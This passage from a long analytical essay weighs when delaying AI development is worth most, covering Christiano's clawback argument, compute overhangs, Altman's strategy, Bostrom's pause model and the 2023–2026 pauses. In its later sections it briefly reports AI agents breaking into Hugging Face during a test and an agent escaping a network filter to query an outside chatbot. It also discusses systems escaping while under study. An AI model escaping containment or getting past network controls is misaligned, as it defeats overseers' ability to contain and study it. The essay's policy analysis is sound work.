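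| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 8 | 1.1 |

For a one-day slowdown, the signs are reversed. Christiano said he felt a similar ambivalence about many forms of pause.

Whatever r is, the speed-up brings the danger threshold closer by 1 − s days, so the preparation window gets shorter for every value of s in his range, even when the figure is positive. The speed-up can be worthwhile only because more of the remaining time comes late, when people can use it better.

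How much more valuable later time is depends on the work. Christiano thought that one extra day for AI policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Three more doublings would make r equal to 8, and a speed-up would then be worthwhile if more than an eighth of the lost time were regained later. For a theorist whose work has to proceed in sequence, r may be no more than 1, in which case no speed-up in the table is worthwhile.

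AI's contribution to research complicates the choice of r. If AI does much of the safety research later, each later day is worth more, but AI will also be doing much of the capabilities research, which makes a later day harder to get back. Christiano thought these two effects cancelled out.

He also applied the argument to the past. If somebody had built GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) in 2010, he thought, AI might have reached its 2023 level in about 2018, so half of the ten-year lead would have been lost. He thought that world would probably have been safer, because further growth would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond.

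However, he thought faster progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety. He mainly used the argument to defend publishing information about what AI systems can do. Such information attracts investment, but he guessed, very roughly, that its benefits were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

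### Why the clawback differs between inputs

Christiano noted that s must average zero over all the inputs to AI progress. If chips, algorithms, investment, trained staff and experience with products all moved forward by one day overnight, everything afterwards would happen a day sooner, and none of that time would be regained later.

If s is above zero for some inputs, it must therefore be below zero for others. A negative value means that a one-day improvement in today's AI brings later AI closer by more than a day. Christiano expected s to be high where investment was still low, because other people could easily expand the work later and would have made the same improvements then. He thought s was probably positive for all software, especially for agents. He put it well below zero for the quantity and quality of computing power.

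In the next table, each input improves today's AI by one day of progress. The figure for agent tools is Christiano's guess, and the other two are invented so that the average is zero.

| Input | Clawback (s) | Later AI arrives sooner by | Net gain if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tools | 0.5 | 0.5 days | 0 |
| Algorithms | 0.2 | 0.8 days | −0.6 |
| Chip production | −0.7 | 1.7 days | −2.4 |
| Average | 0 | 1 day | −1 |

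Christiano wrote that if AI companies bought every available chip today, they could train bigger models next year. The next boost would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to produce more, and the one after that for new factories. Buying existing chips therefore slows later growth, whereas building factories early removes an obstacle to it.

Martin's growth equation can't represent any of this, because it treats capability as a single number whose growth depends only on its current level. If AI skips a year's worth of progress in the model, every later level arrives exactly one year sooner, however steep the curve is. A model can show clawback only if one input can move ahead while the others stay where they were.

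### Holding back a useful technique

Critics have accused Christiano of speeding up dangerous AI through his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using human ratings. RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which attracted more investment.

He replied that holding RLHF back would at best have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt when they realized their mistake. He thought this would cancel most of the delay's benefit. He also thought that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

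One critic thought the effect was much larger. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and estimated that ChatGPT alone did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that language models could already do much more than people believed, and that this gap would have closed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later.

If he is right, RLHF took away little preparation time, but holding it back would also have created only a small overhang, because a gap that closes within months leaves little time for chips or money to build up. The overhang argument is stronger for techniques that people could neglect for years, and publishing those techniques early also does the most to bring forward the arrival of transformative AI.

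It is hard to predict how long others will take to find a technique. One disputed example is asking a model to reason step by step. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that only a small circle around a text-based game called AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years, and that progress was drastically slower because others didn't know it. Christiano disagreed, saying that several people had discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it. On his account, secrecy had almost no effect on when that happened.

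### Altman's preference for short timelines and slow takeoff

Altman made the overhang argument part of OpenAI's strategy in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He divided possible futures into four by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He argued that if AGI came soon, AI companies would find it easier to coordinate, and the smaller compute overhang would probably make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

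Hadshar and Lintz, who reconstructed his argument, pointed out that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. People would have as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument for hurrying therefore holds only if early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely, and if the extra time during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

They found two main reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI came soon. One was that only a handful of companies were at the frontier in 2023, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous, so they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group could later. The other was that a long wait gives computing power more chances to jump, through a new kind of chip, a sudden rise in investment or the end of a government moratorium.

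If this is right, developing AI more slowly could be more dangerous than developing it quickly. The leading company might do best to use up the available chips and money, even if that brought AGI sooner. Releasing a system might also be safer than holding it back, because a rival would probably release something similar later, and the public would then see a bigger jump.

Hadshar and Lintz illustrated the idea with a drawing in which faster progress now leads to slower progress later. A reader objected that both curves take the same time to reach a given level of capability. This is the same-end comparison again, which amounts to setting s at 1, so that all the lost time comes back. Speeding up would then be worthwhile whenever later time is worth any more than time now. With s = 0.5, the faster start would bring the end closer by half of its lead.

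### Altman's plans for more chips

A year after Altman cited a small compute overhang as a reason to hurry, he was trying to raise money for new chip factories, in a plan that commenters put at $7 trillion. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* accuses him of inconsistency, because making many more chips defeats the purpose of developing AI early, while there are still few of them. The post's author later commented that OpenAI had secured deals for up to $1.5 trillion of computing power in 2025.

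One defender answered that anything that speeds AI up makes takeoff slower. A critic replied with two thought experiments. If the next century's technical progress happened tonight, extremely powerful AI would arrive tomorrow, which is as fast as a takeoff could be. If everyone hibernated for 20 years and then resumed where they left off, AI would come 20 years later but takeoff would be no faster. The effect of a delay therefore depends on what keeps growing during it. The critic concluded that anyone who wants a slow takeoff should find the main bottleneck and leave it alone. The critic added that many people who expect today's methods to lead to AGI think chips are a large part of that bottleneck.

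Another defender argued that a stock of today's chips would be less dangerous than the cheap, general-purpose chips in the imagined world without AI investment. Companies now design AI chips for particular kinds of model and install them in clusters of limited size, so the chips might not be able to run a radically different and more powerful AI. Developers also learn from each larger model they build.

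The critic replied that we should compare against our world without Altman's extra factories, where there would be fewer chips of any kind. That is the right comparison for judging Altman's decision. Christiano also expected less clawback from chip production than from any other input, so his argument for improving agents doesn't support building chip factories.

### What OpenAI says now

OpenAI's position has become more cautious, although it still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company doesn't yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without human help. OpenAI adds that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something it should pursue, and promises to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. It doesn't repeat the claim that short timelines are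 safer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposes that leading companies agree on ways to reduce racing between them.

This is less of a reversal than it may seem. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI already expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. Such a limit creates some overhang if chip production continues, so OpenAI already accepted that risk in some circumstances.

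OpenAI has also published figures on how its use of chips changed when it restricted work on one model. In the week after 7 August 2026, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but they match researchers' reports of finding other uses for the chips.

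The restriction therefore left few chips idle. But as soon as it ended, researchers could return the chips to Astra and apply anything they had learned from other models in the meantime. So a limit on one model can lose much of its effect even if no unused chips have built up.

### Whether early arrival leaves more spare chips

One reader of Altman's text thought that early arrival would increase the overhang, rather than reduce it. If transformative AI arrives very soon, developers will not yet have reached the limit of the computing power they could buy, so they will have plenty of room to expand quickly afterwards. Davidson's simulations support this objection. Early arrival went with a faster takeoff in them, partly because developers still had this room to expand.

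The reader later suggested distinguishing two ways AI might take ten years. Researchers might need ten years of continuous work, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Only in the second case would chips improve for ten years without AI research making use of them. This distinction helps Altman's argument, because it then applies to deliberately stopping work and doesn't require every early arrival to be gradual.

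"Overhang" can also refer to what happens after the first AGI. If its makers used a very inefficient method, AI could soon find a better one and run far more copies of itself on the same chips. More years of human research might leave less inefficiency to remove, or more years of cheap chips might let developers be more wasteful. Kokotajlo expected the second, so he thought AGI arriving late could bring the fastest takeoff.

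Altman's argument is therefore a reason not to stop AI research while chips keep improving. It gives much less reason to speed up research already under way, because early success would also leave many chips for AI to take over.

### When the returned time comes too late

Conjecture objected that using up an overhang is the same thing as making AI more capable. Nobody knows which improvement will make a system dangerous, so each attempt to remove an overhang risks creating one, and that risk grows as models improve. If an unused technique were all that was needed to make AI dangerous, applying it early would be a disaster.

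Another commenter worked out the conditions under which early use would be clearly safe, and they are very demanding. People would have to be almost certain that somebody would soon use the potential anyway, and early use would have to leave later progress otherwise unchanged. For example, an impressive demonstration could not attract more investment, and having the better system for longer could not lead to further discoveries.

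Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took part in the debate, replied that the claim was only that an advance has a benefit as well as a drawback, not that every advance is good. The formula includes both, but it counts returned time as useful whenever it comes. Slower progress doesn't help people prepare for the danger threshold if AI crosses it before progress slows down again.

Suppose the danger threshold is four years away and a speed-up brings AI forward by one year. Six months of that year are due to come back, spread evenly over the next six years. The threshold is now about three years and three months away, and just over three months will have come back by then. The effective clawback is therefore 0.27 instead of 0.5, so for the speed-up to break even, later time has to be worth almost four times as much as time now, rather than twice as much.

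Christiano agreed that faster progress now can be significantly harmful if AI capable of causing a catastrophe is very close. If he learned that the language models of 2023 could already be transformative with the right software around them, he would want people to notice the overhang and stop building larger models while they learned to get useful work out of the existing ones.

### Momentum and the historical record

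Progress might also build on itself, so that a speed-up now causes a larger one later. Conjecture drew an exponential curve, raised it slightly near the start, and showed the raised curve reaching dangerous AI much earlier. Shah objected that the "small" rise in the drawing equalled the progress the whole field would otherwise make in a third to a half of the time left.

Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment now and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years. This growth in dollars doesn't show that the lead in time grows. Suppose the field started with $10 billion, so that the extra $2 billion puts it exactly one year ahead. Ten years later the gap has grown to about $12 billion, but the field without the extra money would still need only one year to catch up. Exponential growth by itself therefore gives a clawback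 of zero, neither returning time nor taking more.

Momentum would need a different cause, such as an early success that makes people build chip factories sooner. Christiano included some of this in his estimate. He thought that if AI looked a year more advanced, investment, training and product development would speed up too, but by less than a year, because they also take time. The enormous spending on data centres planned since ChatGPT shows that the effect can be large. If that spending leads companies to build factories years early, an advance in software can have the low clawback that he expected for hardware.

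AI Impacts looked at whether progress in past technologies slowed after an unusually large advance. Suppose a technology usually improves by 10% a year and then improves by 30% in one year. If progress follows an underlying trend, the next advances should be smaller until the technology is back on trend. If advances happen at random, the technology should keep improving by about 10% a year from its new level and stay ahead of the old trend. In the group's data, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress.

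This is only weak evidence against a high clawback. The work was unpublished, the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group did no rigorous statistics. The technologies in it had mostly improved exponentially, so the data may be of little use for predicting progress in a field that is running out of easy gains. The researcher who described the work in 2023 still guessed that faster AI progress now would mean slower progress later. Christiano's average of zero also means that neglected inputs can have a clawback that doesn't show up in a technology's overall record.

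### Whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff

A company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, even if one would be safer. A reader objected to Hadshar and Lintz that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can influence it a little but mainly have the power to make AI arrive sooner. Hadshar and Lintz agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff. A company that hurries in the hope of one is therefore fairly certain to lose time to prepare, but may not make takeoff any slower.

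Another reader defended the gamble with invented odds. In one scenario, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, takeoff depends heavily on overhangs and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both are equally likely, hurrying raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%.

With these numbers, hurrying is the better choice if there is more than about a 2% chance that we are in the second world. But if hurrying lowered survival from 30% to 10% in the first world and raised it from 40% to 50% in the second, it would be the better choice only if the second world were more than twice as likely as the first. The example mainly shows how much the case for hurrying depends on having little to lose if takeoff is fast.

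Events since 2023 have partly tested the argument about coordination. The number of leading companies has stayed small so far, rather than growing as Hadshar and Lintz worried it would. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts found that only five companies had been able to spend the billions needed for a leading general-purpose model, that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace, and that Chinese developers were perhaps eight months behind.

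But a small group doesn't necessarily slow down. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the Treasury had rejected a pause on the grounds that China wouldn't pause either. If companies and governments can't agree to slow down during takeoff, hurrying towards it loses time to prepare without getting the slower takeoff that was supposed to make up for it.

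### How much overhang is left in 2026

There is much less unused potential now than when Christiano and Altman were writing. Computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every seven months, but Second Thoughts reports that demand has grown faster. Rents for H100 chips, which are four years old, had been falling but began to soar in spring 2026. A large stock of idle chips would have kept rents down.

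Chip factories also have less capacity left to switch to AI. Second Thoughts cites an analyst who expected AI to use most of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. The usual forecast is that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, and computing power will no longer be able to grow as fast as it does now.

Chips that are busy with other work can still become an overhang. In 2024, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs. A developer that raised this share from 10% to 50% could train a model with five times as much computing power. On the earlier estimates, that would add about 10 points to its score on Epoch's index, or about seven months of progress. The developer would have to give up almost half of its experiments, and it could not raise the share fivefold again.

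A long halt to chip purchases would also create less overhang than it once would have. Before ChatGPT, demand from video games would have kept driving improvements in the same kinds of chips even without AI. AI now accounts for so much of the demand for advanced chips that a halt might stop production lines and cause manufacturers to lose skills. A ban only on training would affect chip makers less, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models.

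Spending also has less room to grow. If the four largest spenders raised their planned $725 billion for 2026 another tenfold, their spending would exceed a fifth of annual US GDP.

The overhang in techniques is the hardest to measure. In a 2025 discussion, one commenter guessed that using far more computing power on each task could match the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, though at an impractical cost. Another thought that an hour of learning to write better prompts still brought massive gains. Both could be right, since companies have worked much harder on coding than on messier tasks.

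Agents, at least, are no longer neglected. Coding agents have become a main source of revenue for the industry, and Second Thoughts suggests they may be the most important technology of the moment. Christiano's clawback of one half depended on agents receiving little investment, so it is probably too high now. If the true figure is 0.2, a speed-up through better agents is worthwhile only if later time is more than five times as valuable as time now.

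Slower growth in chips would be a form of clawback, because the rapid expansion since 2022 used up factory capacity that would otherwise have been available later. Whether it helps anyone prepare depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If that happens in 2028, a chip shortage that begins to slow progress in 2030 comes too late. If it happens in 2035, the shortage could give researchers several years of slower progress to work with systems much more capable than today's, unless AI's help with research has made up for the missing chips by then.

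## Deciding when a delay is worth most

Companies and governments can choose when to delay AI, whereas nobody chooses when a chip shortage begins. A one-year halt might be worth several ordinary years of preparation, or it might leave people worse off, depending mostly on when it happens and what developers do during it.

### Judging a proposed delay

Anyone assessing a proposal can work through four questions:

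1. Which event does the delay postpone: a product's release, the danger threshold or superintelligence?
2. How much later does that event come, once developers have used any overhang and rivals have responded?
3. Does the delay add calendar years, serial research time or time with capable systems?
4. Who will do what with the extra time, and will they have access to the models they need?

Proposals often fail at the first question. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks because of export controls, and that US officials' concerns delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The companies had already built these models, so the delays only postponed public use. Such a delay helps if the danger comes from customers' use of a model, but not if it comes from the copies the developer runs itself.

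A ban can also begin too late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its letter had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. On the invented gradual path, AI crosses the danger threshold five years before it becomes superintelligent, so a ban that stopped only the step to superintelligence would leave the preparation window unchanged.

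A halt usually delays AI by at most the length of the halt. By the earlier estimates, a one-year ban on training and algorithm research delays AI by only about five months if developers keep buying chips. If the leading company stops alone, the delay can't exceed its lead, because the danger arrives when the next company reaches the same point.

### One year now or one year at the threshold

The gradual path has three early years and one year with capable systems before AI crosses the danger threshold. Suppose a year with capable systems is worth four early years, so the whole window is worth seven early years (3 + 4). Suppose also that developers halt for one year and afterwards make up half of the lost progress (a clawback of 0.5).

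The value of a halt now depends on when developers catch up afterwards. They might catch up at once by training on the chips they bought during the halt, which would shorten the early period. Or the chip overhang might make progress faster in the last stretch, which would leave half a year less with capable systems.

| One-year halt | Early years | Years with capable systems | Value of the window | Gain |
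|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 7 | |
| Now, with quick catching up | 3.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Now, with late catching up | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | −1 |
| Just before the danger threshold | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

The late halt does best because people spend the extra year with much better systems, and because developers catch up only after AI has crossed the danger threshold. Catching up still shortens the period between that threshold and superintelligence by half a year, and people may still be able to prevent a catastrophe during that period. If a year in that period is also worth four early years, the gain falls from 4 to 2.

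The need for serial research isn't by itself a reason to halt now. A theorist who gives every year a weight of 1 gains half a year from an early halt and a full year from a late one. She can start work today and use the extra year at the end, if the late halt happens.

The late halt may not happen. With these numbers, it is the better bet if its chance of happening is above one in eight, since 4 × 0.125 is 0.5. For the theorist, it is the better bet only if that chance is better than even.

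The case for delaying now is therefore strongest for people who doubt that anyone will stop later, because takeoff might be sudden, companies might fail to agree, or AI might cross the threshold before anyone notices. An early delay is also worth more if it slows chip production. Christiano thinks that delaying chip factories by a year could delay later AI by more than a year.

But an early halt can make a late one less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says a pause could backfire if it came so early that people concluded it was pointless and refused to pause again. In the example, a halt now is a net loss if it lowers the chance of a late halt by more than 12.5 percentage points. If people used the early halt to build the means of stopping later, it could be worth far more than half a year.

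A third option is to spread the delay. Developers could work at 80% of their normal pace, so that four years of progress take five. That gives 3.75 early years and 1.25 years with capable systems, for a gain of 1.75 before any clawback. A well-timed halt gains more, but it requires someone to recognise the last safe moment. If developers worked at full pace until AI became transformative and at half pace afterwards, they would gain 4, as with the late halt, and could test each new version.

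### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to calculate the best time to wait. Because he considers only people alive today, he weighs the risk that AI kills everyone against the deaths that waiting allows. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

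In his simplest model, people live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

He then lets the risk fall while people wait. If launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

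E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and k is how fast safety work reduces that risk. The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years people can then expect to live.

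In this model, waiting is worthwhile until the remaining risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that level is 19%. People who start with a 20% risk should then wait only eight months and accept nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, they should wait 2.6 years, until the risk falls to 3.4%. The recommended wait is shorter when safety work is slow because each year of waiting removes less risk.

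### What the model implies about late pauses

In a fuller version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. He assumes that research goes fastest at the start of that pause, when people can first study the real system. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses these rates in its scenarios:

| Period | Length | Risk removed, at a yearly rate |
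|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Start of the pause | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

In the scenario where AGI is five years away and early research removes 10% of the risk a year, the best pause is under four months if today's risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. These runs also discount the future by 3% a year, treat life after AGI as twice as good as life now, and include some risk aversion.

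The rates can be converted into the weights used above. The first year of the pause removes 43% of the remaining risk, as much as five early years that each remove 10% or eleven that each remove 5%. The second year is worth only 1.5 to 2.4 early years. If people already have one year with capable systems and that year uses up the fastest gains, the late halt in the earlier example gains about 2 rather than 4. The late halt would still beat a halt now, but it would need a 21–33% chance of happening instead of 12.5%.

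When Bostrom's model also lets people speed up the years before AGI, doing so is often the best choice. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI five years away and a 20% risk, for example, the best plan is to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years.

This part of the advice depends on the doubtful assumption that research during the pause goes equally fast whether it follows five years of work or none. Claude's safety experiments went better when the agents could read earlier human research, and a theory that takes five serial years won't be ready after 1.3 years. The model also leaves out clawback, although Bostrom separately mentions overhang as a way pauses can go wrong.

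It also treats an undeployed AGI as safe to keep, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A late pause is worth less if the system can escape while people study it.

Bostrom's better suggestion is to use safety tests, so that people keep waiting while tests fail and launch when the results are good enough, rather than fixing a launch date. In the same five-year scenario, averaged over seven possible levels of risk, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to three and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In other scenarios it shortens the wait. Testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

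### The dispute over whose lives count

Most published criticism is about Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. In a comment under the paper, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that even those people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues that the assumptions almost entirely determine the answer. By the same reasoning, he says, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

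In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. He also fears that policymakers will treat Bostrom's results as advice despite his disclaimers.

In reply to the comments, Bostrom said that he doesn't hold this view of ethics overall, but that it may be one part of a better one. He had set aside the question of what would minimise the risk of extinction. He also conceded that if there were other ways to make people safe from death and collapse, even concern only for people alive now would favour a much slower pace.

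The recommended delay can differ widely between models. Under the rule in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), humanity should wait until another year's proportional gain in safety is no larger than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose that other risk is 0.1% a year, the risk from launching AI today is 20%, and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's simplest model. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the wait is about seven years in Binder's model and 2.6 years in Bostrom's.

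Habryka is therefore right that the ethical assumption largely decides how long to wait. It has less influence on when a short pause does the most good, because that depends on when safety research goes fastest. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) similarly concludes from the paper, in *Import AI 445*, that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

### The six-month pause of 2023

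In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. If the labs refused, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. No leading lab publicly agreed to the pause.

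The letter compared a world with the pause to the same world without it, but didn't allow for developers catching up afterwards. During the pause, they could have kept buying chips, training smaller models and improving algorithms. At the growth rates estimated earlier, a six-month halt to all training and algorithm research would delay AI by about two and a half months. If algorithm research had continued, the delay would have been even shorter.

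Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, replied that September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that alignment research needs feedback from the newest models, and that a pause would push researchers back towards theory. She also expected a realistic pause to leave out hardware and some countries, so research would move to places with weaker rules and the accumulated chips would make takeoff faster once the pause ended. She assumed that takeoff would be gradual without a pause.

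Nobody paused, so what has happened since can't directly show who was right. It does support Belrose's point about feedback, since Leike's alignment results and the experiments in which AI agents did safety research both came from models far better than GPT-4. Her point about overhang was stronger in 2023, when the overhang was much larger.

Her worry about other countries is still reasonable. If Chinese developers are about eight months behind, an American pause would postpone the danger by at most about eight months unless they paused too. The delay might be longer if they depend on copying American advances.

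Some of the work the letter asked for happened without a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks before the end of 2023, and Britain founded its AI safety institute. But the companies wrote their own rules and could change them. A six-month pause might have produced something more binding, although even New York needed much longer than that to pass a narrow law and bring it into force.

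The proposal looks weak as a way to postpone the danger threshold. OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical for cyber capability until three and a half years later, and researchers in 2023 couldn't have tested agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A better justification for the proposal would have been that it would make a later pause easier.

### Pauses and pacing in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, and OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September. In between, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

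| Pledge, pause or proposal | Length | What stops | What continues | Comparison behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old pledge | Until safeguards are adequate | Anthropic's development | Rivals' development | Anthropic with and without safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy since February | Not fixed | Anthropic's development, if it has a significant lead | Rivals' development | Anthropic stopping while a close rival carries on |
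| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | None | Nothing yet | All development | A future in which people can slow AI and one in which they can't |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Some reinforcement learning on the newest models | Work on other models | OpenAI with and without stronger controls |
| OpenAI, September | Until OpenAI trusts its safeguards | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Work on weaker models and at rivals | OpenAI with and without stronger controls |
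| Amodei, September | One or two years | The current pace, if others agree | Slower development | The same race with and without coordination |

Anthropic's change follows from asking what a pause achieves if others keep developing AI. According to Semafor, the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead. A pause by a company two months ahead can postpone the danger by at most two months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls it relatively attractive for a leader to pause until its lead is used up, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months.

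This reasoning leaves out one benefit of the old pledge to stop, which is that it gave the company's rivals some reason to think they could stop too. Without such a promise, the labs face the problem that Axios described in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), where they increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but each would lose too much by slowing down alone.

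OpenAI's August pauses were too short to delay the danger threshold much, and its researchers shifted most of the affected chips to other models. A better test of the pauses is whether the company improved its controls in that time. On 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, so two or three weeks had evidently not been enough to fix containment.

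The September pause ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date, which is closer to Bostrom's policy of waiting for good test results. However, OpenAI decides for itself when it has met the condition. The pause also covers tests in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools. That is sensible if the tests are dangerous, but researchers then can't use the pause to run some of the experiments that make a late delay so valuable.

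*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures when Willison wrote about it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI later. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They say the world may need "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi endorses the request and would go somewhat further.

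In the worked example, such tools are worth as much as a one-year halt today if they raise the chance of a late halt by 12.5 percentage points. They also create no overhang, because nobody has stopped working. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the option to slow AI down in future "extremely valuable".

The option to halt is useful only if people can build it in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. A treaty on training runs might take as long as the EU's AI Act did, and it would also need inspectors and a way to check how data centres are used. If the danger threshold is four years away, that work has to start almost immediately, even though the halt should come late.

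Developers could gain Amodei's extra year or two in several ways. If they stopped training and algorithm research now but kept buying chips, they would have to stop for about 2.4 years to delay AI by one year. If they slowed down together instead, three years of progress would take four years at 75% of the normal pace, or five at 60%. The case for the first extra year is much stronger than the case for the second, because on Bostrom's rates, a first year spent with systems close to the dangerous kind would be worth five to eleven early years, and a second would be worth about two.

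In his essay, Amodei also asks for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could help identify the threshold, but they can't add a year by themselves. Competing companies would have to slow down together to gain that year, probably with China's cooperation, which the US Treasury doesn't expect.
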